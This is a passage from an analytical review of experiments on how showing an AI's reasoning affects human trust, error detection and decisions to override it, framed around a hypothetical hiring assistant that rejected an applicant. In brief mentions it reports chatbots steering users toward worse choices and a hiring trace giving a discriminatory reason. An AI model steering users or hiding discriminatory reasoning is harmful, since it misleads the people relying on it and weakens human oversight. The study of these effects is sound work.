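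The finding that an openly discriminatory reason raises blame for the people behind the system seems the safest to apply to traces. Such a reason has many more chances to appear in a trace than in a rejection letter written with lawyers in mind. Suppose Novak's trace had included "gaps like this are usually childcare, and the last two hires with children left early". The evidence from Taylor's case suggests that readers would blame the developer much more, and probably the employer too, but would hardly change their view of the assistant. The developer and the employer also decide whether anyone sees the trace, so they have a reason to replace it with a summary or switch it off.

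## How reading a reasoning trace changes trust

A recruiter who reads the assistant's reasoning might trust its recommendations more, but that isn't always an improvement. Suppose the recruiter would accept 30 of the 40 recommendations without seeing the reasoning and 35 after reading it. The reasoning has helped if the five extra recommendations are sound, but if one of them is Novak's rejection, some of the added trust is misplaced.

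Trust is better placed when people accept more of an AI's good answers, fewer of its bad ones, or both. An overall trust rating can't show this, so researchers also need to record separately how people respond to right and wrong answers. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) similarly measures how well people find errors in a model's reasoning separately from how well their trust fits the visible evidence.

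### Accepting right and wrong answers

The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues allows this comparison because half of the AI's answers were wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays: the answer alone, the raw trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing only that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer.

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 percent, when participants saw only the answer. It was 43.9 percent with the one-sided explanation, 43.6 with the summary, 41.9 with the raw trace and 40.9 with the arguments for and against. Yet the paper's introduction reports that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust. A footnote attributes the high figure for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups had the same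 limitation.

False trust can fall because people accept fewer wrong answers or because they accept more right ones. To separate the two, we can use recall, the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy, the share of all their judgments that were correct. Since half the answers were right, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers that people rejected. Rearranging gives:

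wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

When participants saw only the answer, recall (the share of correct answers they accepted) was 60.9 percent and accuracy was 53.8 percent, so they accepted about 53 percent of the wrong answers. With the raw trace, recall rose to 76 percent and, by the same calculation, participants accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers. They accepted 58 percent of the wrong answers with the one-sided explanation and 47 percent with arguments for and against.

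The paper also states these rates directly in another table, with slightly different numbers. In that version, the small rise in wrong answers accepted with the trace disappears:

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 57.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 64.5% |
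| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 58.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 66.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 57.3% |

The last column shows how much people trusted the AI, and the column before it shows how well placed that trust was. Arguments for and against did not change how many answers people accepted overall, but led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With the raw trace, people accepted more answers overall and told right answers from wrong ones equally well.

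The trace raised acceptance only for right answers, whereas a display that only persuaded people would make them accept more wrong answers too. Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" therefore doesn't fit the trace well. It fits the one-sided explanation a little better, since people who saw that explanation also accepted about four percentage points more of the wrong answers.

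The significance tests are inconclusive because they compare every other display only with the arguments for and against. Those arguments led to more accurate judgments than the answer alone (p = 0.032) and fewer accepted wrong answers than the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). The raw trace did not differ reliably from the arguments on either measure. Palod and colleagues never test the trace against the answer alone, the comparison their claim about traces requires.

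A rough calculation from the published percentages, treating every judgment as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the rise in right answers accepted with the trace and about 0.13 for the improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is probably weaker than this, because each participant made eight judgments. The trace may have helped people recognise right answers, but 25 people per group are too few to be sure. The experiment provides no evidence that the trace led people to accept more wrong answers.

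### When a confusing trace is useful

Participants said the raw trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 56.5 percent of cases, the lowest figure for any explanation. The one-sided explanation had the highest, at 83 percent, although a different model had written it without seeing the trace.

Participants accepted 86.7 percent of the answers when they found the trace helpful, but only 35.6 percent when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct more often with traces they found unhelpful (66.7 percent) than with those they found helpful (55.8 percent). Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a muddled trace may have worked as a warning.

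If signs that the model struggled help readers spot wrong answers, a summary could make those answers harder to spot by leaving some of the signs out. In the researchers' sample trace, the model is solving an integral when it writes "But wait" about a formula and derives it again before going on. The summary states the formula and goes straight to the result. In this experiment, the summary separated right from wrong answers less well than the trace, but the difference is too small to rely on.

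Prior knowledge may also matter. Among participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, 58.9 percent of judgments were correct with the trace and 46.7 percent with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 63.6 percent were correct with the trace and 80 percent with the answer alone. There were probably few such cases, because the researchers recruited people who were unlikely to be able to solve the problems. But Novak's recruiter presumably knows something about hiring payroll clerks, and an experienced recruiter might abandon a sound first impression after reading a long argument.

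The false trust figures would also be much lower for a more reliable AI. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, but the AI was right nine times out of ten, false trust would be about 9 percent with the answer alone and 7 percent with the trace. People would still accept more than half of the wrong answers they saw, but they would see far fewer of them. Anyone who applies these results to a product therefore needs to know how often its AI is wrong.

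### More trust in the same answers

A larger experiment found that people trusted an AI more after seeing its reasoning but did no better with its help. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Participants could ask a chatbot as many questions as they liked. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, one saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer, and one saw a full trace before pressing a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right exactly half the time.

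| Average | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |

The fairest test compares the summary with the answer alone, because both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, a small but reliable increase, and had no reliable effect on the number of problems solved. Participants rated their trust only once, at the end, so the study can't show whether they trusted right answers more than wrong ones. But if the summaries had helped them trust the right answers more, they should have solved more problems.

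The questions participants answered might also have contributed to the increase. After each problem, the two groups that saw reasoning rated how useful it was, whether it matched the answer and how confident they were in the answer. Being asked about the reasoning thirty times could draw more attention to it than ordinary use does.

The full trace had a similar effect on trust, but people who saw it solved fewer problems than either other group. The trace may not have caused this difference. Fernandes and colleagues used a different model for this group, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's full reasoning is not available. The two models scored equally on the ten problems, but one may have been worse at explaining them or answering follow-up questions. The button also made the final answer optional.

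People in all three groups overestimated how well they had done. The overestimate was largest with the full trace because people in that group scored lower, not because they guessed higher scores for themselves. The summary did not reliably increase the overestimate compared with the answer alone. The study is therefore weak evidence that reading a trace makes people overrate themselves, but it shows that people can do worse with a trace without noticing.

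Participants' comments suggest that they read the reasoning for different purposes. Among those who saw full traces, about 35 percent used the chatbot as their main source of answers, and 21 percent worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the reasoning. Among those who saw summaries, 28 percent did the first and 29 percent did the second. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the text a burden, and one participant asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

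The two experiments' results may be compatible because the tasks differed. Palod and colleagues asked people to check an answer, while Fernandes and colleagues asked them to solve a problem and let them use the AI however they wanted. A trace that helps someone judge an answer could still distract them from working out their own. Screening forty applications involves both tasks, and a busy recruiter might only check the AI's answers.

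### Agreeing with the verdict

People may trust a reasoning trace because they agree with its conclusion. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Critical or Compliant?* by introducing controlled errors into a model's reasoning. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a moral situation, the AI's reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was sound, missed an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

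Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict, and finally whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments:

| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

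Trust and agreement were very closely related (a correlation of 0.82), and Park and colleagues conclude that users often equate the two, whatever the flaws in the reasoning. That conclusion goes too far, because contradictions and invented details lowered trust by about a point. The researchers assigned these flaws at random, so the flaws probably caused the drop.

The correlation has several possible explanations. People who agree with a verdict may read the reasoning less carefully, as Park and colleagues suspect, but finding an error may also lead people to disagree with the verdict. Participants answered the question about errors first, which lends some support to the second explanation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that agreement reduces attention.

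When the reasoning was flawed, participants who noticed an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it. Those who missed it trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Reading a flawed trace can therefore lower trust, but only if the reader notices the error.

Missing steps are particularly hard to notice. Suppose Novak had listed her up-to-date certification on her application and the assistant's trace never mentioned it. Every sentence in the trace could be true, and the recruiter would have to remember the certification to notice the omission. Park and colleagues examined explanations from six current models and found that missing steps were the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 percent of the explanations. Some of these omissions may have been harmless, since people also leave out steps that seem too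 obvious to state.

Real users might catch even fewer errors than Park's participants did, because nobody asks a recruiter whether each trace contains an error. But a recruiter can check the trace against the application and has some experience with the assistant. Park's participants judged a single case from a system they had never used, so they were more like the onlookers in blame experiments than like users.

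### Sounding certain

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded by adding words such as "might" and "possibly" to some versions and "definitely" and "obvious" to others. Participants reported errors in 50 percent of cases with hedged wording, 47 percent with neutral wording and 41 percent with confident wording. The wording had no reliable effect on how much they trusted the system.

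These percentages appear to include both the sound and the damaged reasoning. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, including errors that weren't there, without necessarily making them worse at finding real ones. Park and colleagues report that the effect was clearest for missing steps, where readers have the least information to judge by.

Certainty did affect trust in a smaller experiment. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people an AI's answers to six factual questions, each with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning ended with an expression of certainty, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", an expression of doubt, or neither. The researchers also put a mistake in the reasoning for half of the answers.

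After a statement of certainty, people's trust in the information averaged 4.14 out of 5, and they adopted 96 percent of the answers. With no statement, trust averaged 3.97 and adoption was 91 percent. After a statement of doubt, trust averaged 3.75 and adoption was 84 percent. Mistakes in the reasoning lowered trust from 4.09 to 3.81 and adoption from 94 to 86 percent.

The two studies' different results for confidence may come from their designs. Each of Sun's participants saw all three kinds of statement, so the contrast was obvious, while Park's participants saw one version and had nothing to compare it with. An explicit sentence about certainty is also harder to miss than a few adverbs. A recruiter reading forty traces in an afternoon is more like Sun's participants, and might start using phrases such as "I'm confident" to decide which applications to check. This would be sensible only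 if the assistant were more accurate when it expressed more confidence, and in Sun's experiment the researchers assigned the confidence statements independently of whether the reasoning was correct.

The lower adoption of answers with flawed reasoning probably doesn't reflect better-placed trust. In the paper's example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California, yet the AI still correctly answers no. Anyone who rejected that answer because of the reasoning rejected a true statement. Their lower trust in the system was more reasonable, since an AI that puts Miami in California may well get the next question wrong.

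Neither experiment included people who saw an answer without reasoning, so the results show which features of a trace raise or lower trust, but not whether the recruiter would trust the assistant more with a trace than without one.

### Easy reading

Researchers often attribute the persuasive power of traces to fluency, or how easy a text is to take in. When an explanation feels easy to follow, people can mistake that feeling for evidence that they understand it or that it is true. Fernandes and colleagues think something like this happened in their experiment, where participants who saw reasoning found the chatbot more interesting and exciting than those who saw only answers. On a scale from −3 to +3, this rating was 0.73 for answers alone and about 1.3 with either the summary or the full trace.

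Participants who enjoyed the chatbot more also overestimated their scores more. Trust did not predict the overestimate once the analysis accounted for enjoyment. Fernandes and colleagues interpret this as people using a pleasant interaction as a sign that they were doing well. But participants rated their enjoyment after estimating their scores, so those who believed they had done well might have looked back on the chatbot more fondly. The researchers also didn't measure or vary fluency.

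The exam experiment partly fits the fluency explanation. The one-sided explanation was short and tidy, participants rated it the most helpful, and they accepted more wrong answers with it than with any other display. Fluency doesn't easily explain the results for the raw trace, though. People found the trace the least helpful, but they still accepted far more right answers with it than people who saw no explanation. Some may have followed enough of the mathematics to recognise good work, while others may have been impressed by the amount of it.

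### Does time spent thinking earn trust?

Reasoning takes time, and a long wait could suggest that the AI is working hard. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested the effect of waiting when no trace was shown. They gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and a chatbot that began to reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants saw only a pulsing cursor while they waited.

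People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the replies as more thoughtful (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than people who waited 2 seconds (5.76). The 9-second group also found the replies more useful than the 2-second group did. Trust in the information did not change reliably with wait time. Group averages were already high, between 5.80 and 6.19, so trust had limited room to rise.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others worried about a poor connection or an inefficient model, especially when the wait was long. Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that a designer could make a model seem more powerful than it is by slowing it down. The experiment partly supports this, since delays increased perceived thoughtfulness and, at 9 seconds, perceived usefulness, but not trust.

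A much larger study suggests that watching text appear matters more than waiting for it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analysed votes on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. When a model had already answered the same prompt, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored one all at once.

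Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that visitors had judged both when the text appeared gradually and when it appeared all at once. The same text won 57 percent of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared at once. Visitors also marked the instant version as complete less often, and as superficial or incorrect more often. Votes measure preference, not trust, but calling an answer incorrect is fairly close to distrusting it.

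Once an answer had started to appear, a longer wait did not detectably increase the credit visitors gave it. The researchers estimated the effect using days when a company's busy servers slowed its answers, and could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points from doubling the wait. Slower answers did make visitors less likely to ask another question.

One possible explanation is that people give an AI credit for work they can see. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research in which customers valued a travel website more when they could watch it searching, even though the results were identical. But text that unfolds at a comfortable pace may also be easier to read, and the votes don't distinguish between the two explanations. Visible effort can also lower people's trust in a machine. In another study that Chen and colleagues describe, people thought an algorithm's slow predictions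 were less accurate, apparently because they expected prediction to be easy for it.

Sun and colleagues found no reliable difference in trust between reasoning that appeared immediately, after a short delay or when the participant pressed a button. Each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The result is at least consistent with the votes, because a delay before a finished block of text makes people wait without showing them any work.

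A raw trace usually gives people more to read than an answer alone, a longer wait and more text to watch as it appears. A fair comparison text would therefore need to be as long as the trace and appear at the same pace, but contain no reasoning towards an answer.

### Trusting a chooser or trusting an expert

None of these studies asked participants whether the AI could have given a different answer, so none can show that trust changes because an AI seems to choose. Perceived competence explains their results more easily. Mistakes in the reasoning lowered trust in the experiments by Park and Sun, as we would expect if people read a trace as a sample of the AI's work. The chatbot that displayed expert aims raised a combined rating of understanding and trust, which also fits this explanation. But the explanation is still an interpretation, since the researchers didn't test whether a change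 in perceived competence caused the change in trust.

In the experiment on waiting, a longer wait made the chatbot's replies seem more thoughtful, and many people said it was thinking, yet they trusted it no more. This is a small piece of evidence against a link between apparent deliberation and trust. But a person can believe that a machine is thinking without believing that it has a choice. For example, few people would expect a calculator that took 20 seconds over a long division to decide on a different answer, even if it seemed to be thinking.

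Arguments for and against an answer come closest to stated alternatives. For the sample integral, the argument against the AI's answer was that a sign error would lead to option B instead. Participants who saw arguments like this accepted fewer wrong answers, perhaps because they learned where to look for a mistake. They had no particular reason to think the AI had considered and rejected option B.

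Perceived choice could increase or decrease trust. A recruiter might value an assistant that can depart from a rule when an applicant's circumstances call for it. But the recruiter might also distrust an assistant that could have decided either way on Novak, because its next recommendation would be harder to predict than if it followed a simple rule about employment gaps.

Researchers could test this by giving people matched traces with and without a rejected alternative, then measuring perceived choice, trust and how good people think the assistant is at judging applications. If the alternative changed perceived choice and trust but not the assistant's apparent skill, perceived choice would be a plausible cause of the change in trust. The alternative would need careful wording. The line about a phone interview in Novak's trace, for example, could affect both perceived choice and apparent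 skill, because it suggests that the assistant had another option and also shows it coming up with the question a good recruiter would have asked.

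## How visible reasoning affects decisions to override

Overruling an AI is most useful when the person knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose a former colleague of Novak's had told the recruiter that she left work to care for a parent. The recruiter could then disregard the trace's argument about her fourteen-month gap. In a hiring experiment that tested this kind of situation, people who read the AI's reasoning relied less on what they knew than people who saw only its recommendation.

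### Knowing something the AI doesn't

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. About six in ten had some real hiring experience. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined who was worth hiring, and participants had to work out the pattern from ten past decisions.

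For each candidate, participants first decided alone whether to hire. They then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. A second group read a paragraph of reasoning, and a third read several paragraphs. The message lasted about as long as the single paragraph took to appear, so waiting time can't explain the difference between the first two groups.

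In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI had only the scores for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw the personality score. The researchers told them that the AI still lacked it, and trained them again on the ten past decisions with that score included. The researchers had designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people who could not see the personality score and less accurate than people who could.

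| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first phase | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, second phase | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between phases (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups disagreed with the AI more often once they had the extra score, and all became more accurate. But the groups that read reasoning disagreed less than the group that didn't, and their accuracy improved less. These differences are statistically significant, though the one between gains of 18.2 and 16.2 points is only barely so (p = 0.042). Shortening the reasoning didn't help, since agreement with the AI was about the same whether the reasoning was brief or extensive.

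Both texts were rewritten from a raw trace. The researchers had a language model rewrite the full reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as three reasons for the recommendation. The prompt asked for a first-person narrative that read like someone working things out in the moment. The brief version kept only the first reason, and its prompt ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide".

The rewriting probably removed most of the doubts and false starts. Their removal could matter a lot, because muddled traces may have led readers to suspect wrong answers in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues. The hiring result therefore applies best to reasoning summaries that argue for a recommendation. A trace like Novak's, which mentions that the gap could have an ordinary reason, might have a different effect.

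The researchers also didn't ask whether participants thought the AI could have recommended something else. Their sample text ends with "my decision is 0", where 0 means not hiring, so it presents the AI as a decision-maker. But no group read the same arguments in impersonal wording, so the arguments alone might have persuaded people just as well.

### Agreement and override

Chen, Gao and Liang describe higher agreement as higher trust, but agreement measures behavior, and it includes cases in which participants had already reached the same decision alone.

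A small rise in agreement could reflect a much larger change in how readily people give way to the AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that participants' first decisions matched the AI's in 65 of every 100 cases in every group, and that nobody switched away from the AI's answer. To reach 77.3 percent agreement, people who saw no reasoning would have had to switch to the AI's answer in about 12 of the other 35 cases, or 35 percent. People who saw extensive reasoning would have had to switch in about 17, or 48 percent.

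Agreement could also rise without participants changing their decisions to match the AI's more often. After twenty rounds of reading how the AI compared candidates with past cases, they may have started to use the same method themselves, which would have made their first decisions match the AI's more often. Since the experiment recorded both first and final decisions, researchers could check this by calculating how often participants switched to the AI's decision.

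### The effect over 100 decisions

In the second phase, people who saw no reasoning overrode the AI in about 23 of every 100 decisions, and people who saw reasoning did so in 18 or 19. Showing reasoning reduced overrides by almost a fifth. For a recruiter with forty applications, this would mean agreeing with the assistant fewer than two extra times.

The harm depends on whether the missing overrides would have been good ones. Because each decision was either to hire or not to hire, the published figures allow a rough estimate:

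change in accuracy = extra agreements with good advice − extra agreements with bad advice

With extensive reasoning, users agreed with the AI 4.4 more times per 100 decisions, and their accuracy improved by 3.2 points less. If their accuracy in the second phase was also 3.2 points lower, about 3.8 of the extra agreements were with bad advice and 0.6 with good advice.

That is probably too pessimistic, because a group can also gain less if it starts out more accurate. Chen, Gao and Liang say that reasoning made people modestly more accurate in the first phase, when the AI knew as much as they did. Agreement rose by only 2 points in that phase, so accuracy probably rose by no more than 2 points. If it rose by the full 2, accuracy in the second phase was only 1.2 points lower with reasoning than without it, and about 2.8 of the 4.4 extra agreements were with bad advice.

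On either estimate, people should have made most of the missing overrides. Reading the reasoning led them to make between one and three fewer correct decisions in every hundred. This effect is small for one recruiter but could add up for a company that screens thousands of applicants.

### Written rationales in a real competition

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied people screening real entries to a competition for ideas to improve global health equity, run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 entries were good enough for the next round.

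Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or such a recommendation with a written rationale. Lane and colleagues say the rationales were plausible narratives that did not reveal how the model worked, so they were closer to post-hoc explanations than to reasoning traces.

With either kind of AI advice, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. The rationale made no difference when the AI recommended passing an entry or failing it on an objective criterion. But when it recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts responded much like everyone else.

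So the rationale influenced screeners most when it was hardest to check. A recruiter can look up whether Novak has done payroll work in the past fourteen months, but if the assistant wrote that she "seems unlikely to stay", the recruiter would have only the assistant's argument and a hunch to go on.

A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), analyses 3,002 decisions. Its conference abstract reports that screeners with AI were 19 percent more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when rejecting ideas. Another version of the abstract, reposted by the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, gives the increase as 19 percentage points.

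The 19-point figure seems more likely to mean percentage points. The technology firm Okoone, in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, reports that screeners agreed with the AI's recommendation about 75 percent of the time when they saw it, with or without a rationale. Screeners who worked without AI reached the same decision 54 percent of the time. The figure seems to measure the effect of having AI advice, while the rationale mainly affected which advice people followed.

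The versions also differ on whether explained advice was better than no AI. In the conference version, both kinds of advice led to better decisions than screening without AI, and adding a rationale did not improve them further. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a revised version in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales there led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The researchers say that rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice.

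### Reading instead of checking

According to Wright, the revised paper's explanation is that people read the persuasive text instead of verifying the recommendation themselves. An eye-tracking experiment on hospital rosters supports part of this explanation. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who saw explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. But they didn't accept reliably more of the AI's advice or feel reliably more confident.

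Lane and colleagues also tracked screeners' mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more when the AI recommended rejecting an entry on an objective criterion were more likely to overrule it, particularly if the AI gave a rationale. The rationale may have given careful readers something specific to check, or the screeners may already have disagreed with the AI and clicked around for evidence to support their view.

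*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a pattern similar to the one in the screening experiment. Written explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions but did not substantially change the accuracy of their decisions, however persuasive the text was. There is now reasonably consistent evidence that a fluent argument makes people follow AI advice a little more, but much less evidence that it helps them decide when to follow it.

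### Explanations that prompt overrides

Some explanations make people override an AI more often. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants made lending decisions using an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have earned the most profit.

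However, when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan sees this as consistent with wilful ignorance. A recruiter whose manager rewards speed might have a similar reason to leave the assistant's reasoning panel closed.

Overrides prompted by suspicion aren't necessarily more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender than when they highlighted task-relevant information, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others. The increase is about as large as the decrease in the hiring experiment, so the effect of visible reasoning on overrides may depend mostly on what the reasoning contains.

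An explanation can also help people use private knowledge. In a second experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when the explanations complemented their own knowledge and made their decisions more accurate. Novak's trace, for example, could show that the assistant had counted the employment gap against her, so a recruiter who knew the reason for the gap would know what to correct.

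The hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang largely excluded this benefit because the researchers had already told participants which score the AI lacked. This helped isolate persuasion but made the experiment a less complete test of whether showing reasoning is useful. Real recruiters often don't know what an assistant has taken into account, and a trace may be their only way to find out.

### Blame for ignoring advice

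People may follow an AI's recommendation even when it doesn't persuade them. The recruiter might think the assistant is wrong about Novak but worry about having to defend overriding it if she turns out to be a bad hire.

Hanson, Starr and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Advice*, studied how onlookers judge people and robots that receive moral advice. In an experiment, 1,326 participants judged deciders more harshly for ignoring advice, especially when a robot ignored a human. The recruiter is a human ignoring a machine, so the penalty could be smaller. A recommendation about a payroll clerk is also not obviously moral advice.

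In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 555 participants blamed advisers about as much as they would have if the advisers had made the decision themselves. If this holds for hiring, onlookers could blame Novak's assistant almost as much as if it had rejected her on its own, even though the recruiter had formal authority over the decision.

A 2025 study of radiologists' liability by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, published in NEJM AI, comes closer to the recruiter's position. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

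The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI and whether it had found the abnormality. Jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist liable for missing an abnormality that the AI had found. According to the medical imaging company AZmed, 72.9 percent of jurors found against the radiologist in that situation. Jurors were more lenient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed it. Bernstein told Brown University that missing something an AI had caught could be worse for radiologists than missing it without any AI.

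Telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes reduced the penalty, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. This makes sense because a radiologist has better reason to disagree with an AI that often flags healthy scans.

The radiologist was wrong in every version of these cases, so the experiment measured only the penalty for a bad override. But people have to decide whether to override before they know who is right, and the difference in penalties could still influence them.

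Suppose a recruiter expects 3 units of blame for wrongly overruling the assistant and 2 for wrongly following it. If the recruiter is 60 percent sure that the assistant is wrong, the expected blame is the same either way:

- overrule it: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2
- follow it: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

In a hypothetical example, a recruiter who only wanted to avoid blame would need to be more than 60 percent sure before overruling the assistant, compared with more than 50 percent for one who only wanted to be right. The studies measured how onlookers assign blame, but did not establish how much blame users expect or whether expecting blame changes their decisions.

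Hiring may make the imbalance worse. Employers see a bad hire every day, but they rarely hear again from a good applicant they reject. Novak's case is unusual because someone found out. This difference in visibility could be one reason the competition screeners were particularly willing to follow advice to reject, although Okoone reports that the researchers also link that willingness to people's tendency to give negative information more weight.

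### Whether a rationale makes disagreement riskier

A written rationale could increase the blame for a bad override, but this is an inference. The radiology experiment varied what the AI had found and whether jurors knew its error rates. It did not compare an AI that gave reasons with one that didn't.

The path model gives some support to the inference, because people assign more blame to someone who could have foreseen a harm. With a bare recommendation to reject, the recruiter knows only that something may be wrong. If the rationale included "two references mention repeated payroll errors", and the recruiter hired the applicant anyway, the recruiter could hardly claim not to have known. The company might also keep a copy of the rationale, which would make it easy to prove that the recruiter was warned.

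A visibly weak rationale could have the opposite effect, making disagreement easier to defend, as the error rates did in the radiology study. A recruiter who overruled the assistant on Novak could point out that its reasoning included a possible innocent explanation that it had not tried to check.

A visible rationale probably makes overriding the AI riskier for the user when the argument is good and safer when it is bad. Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors the same mistaken override with a strong rationale, a weak rationale or none. They would also need to ask users how much blame they expect before deciding whether to override, since fear of blame can affect the decision only if users feel it at the time. Any legal duty to oversee the AI could also change those expectations.

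### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One simple remedy is to have people record their own decision before they see the AI's. An experiment on diagnosing skin disease, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, gives this some support. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view.

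Whether lower reliance is an improvement depends on who is using the AI. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Clinicians were better at resisting bad advice and performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction. Making their own decision first could protect non-experts from bad explanations, but it could also make them too slow to accept good ones.

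Deciding alone before seeing the AI's recommendation doesn't remove the influence of its reasoning. Everyone in the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang decided alone first, and those who then read the reasoning still agreed with the AI more often than those who didn't. The experiment can't show how much deciding first helped, because no group skipped that step.

Deciding first might also reduce the fear of blame. In a follow-up by the radiology researchers, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Jurors who were told that the radiologist had also read the scan independently assigned less liability than those told that the radiologist had looked at it only after the AI. AJMC (2026) notes that the researchers don't know whether an independent reading would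 also reduce perceived liability when the AI misses the problem.

That result suggests a recruiter with a recorded first opinion would have some protection when overruling the assistant. But it comes from onlookers judging a doctor, and nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to overrule an AI.

### Stating reasons and arguing back

In a more demanding version, people state their own reasons before they read the AI's. Fernandes and colleagues recommend something like this but didn't test it in their experiment with logic problems.

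The study tested a milder version of this remedy by hiding the final answer from the full-trace group behind a button, to encourage people to form a tentative answer first. That group's low scores are only weak evidence against the remedy, because the group also used a different model and nobody had to write down an answer or a reason before reading the trace.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways to protect people from chatbots that steered them towards particular choices. People without protection followed the chatbot's recommendation 71.7 percent of the time, and warnings during the conversation reduced this to 53.7 percent. In one scenario, half of the unprotected participants chose a more expensive hotel with worse ratings, compared with 13 percent of those who saw the warnings.

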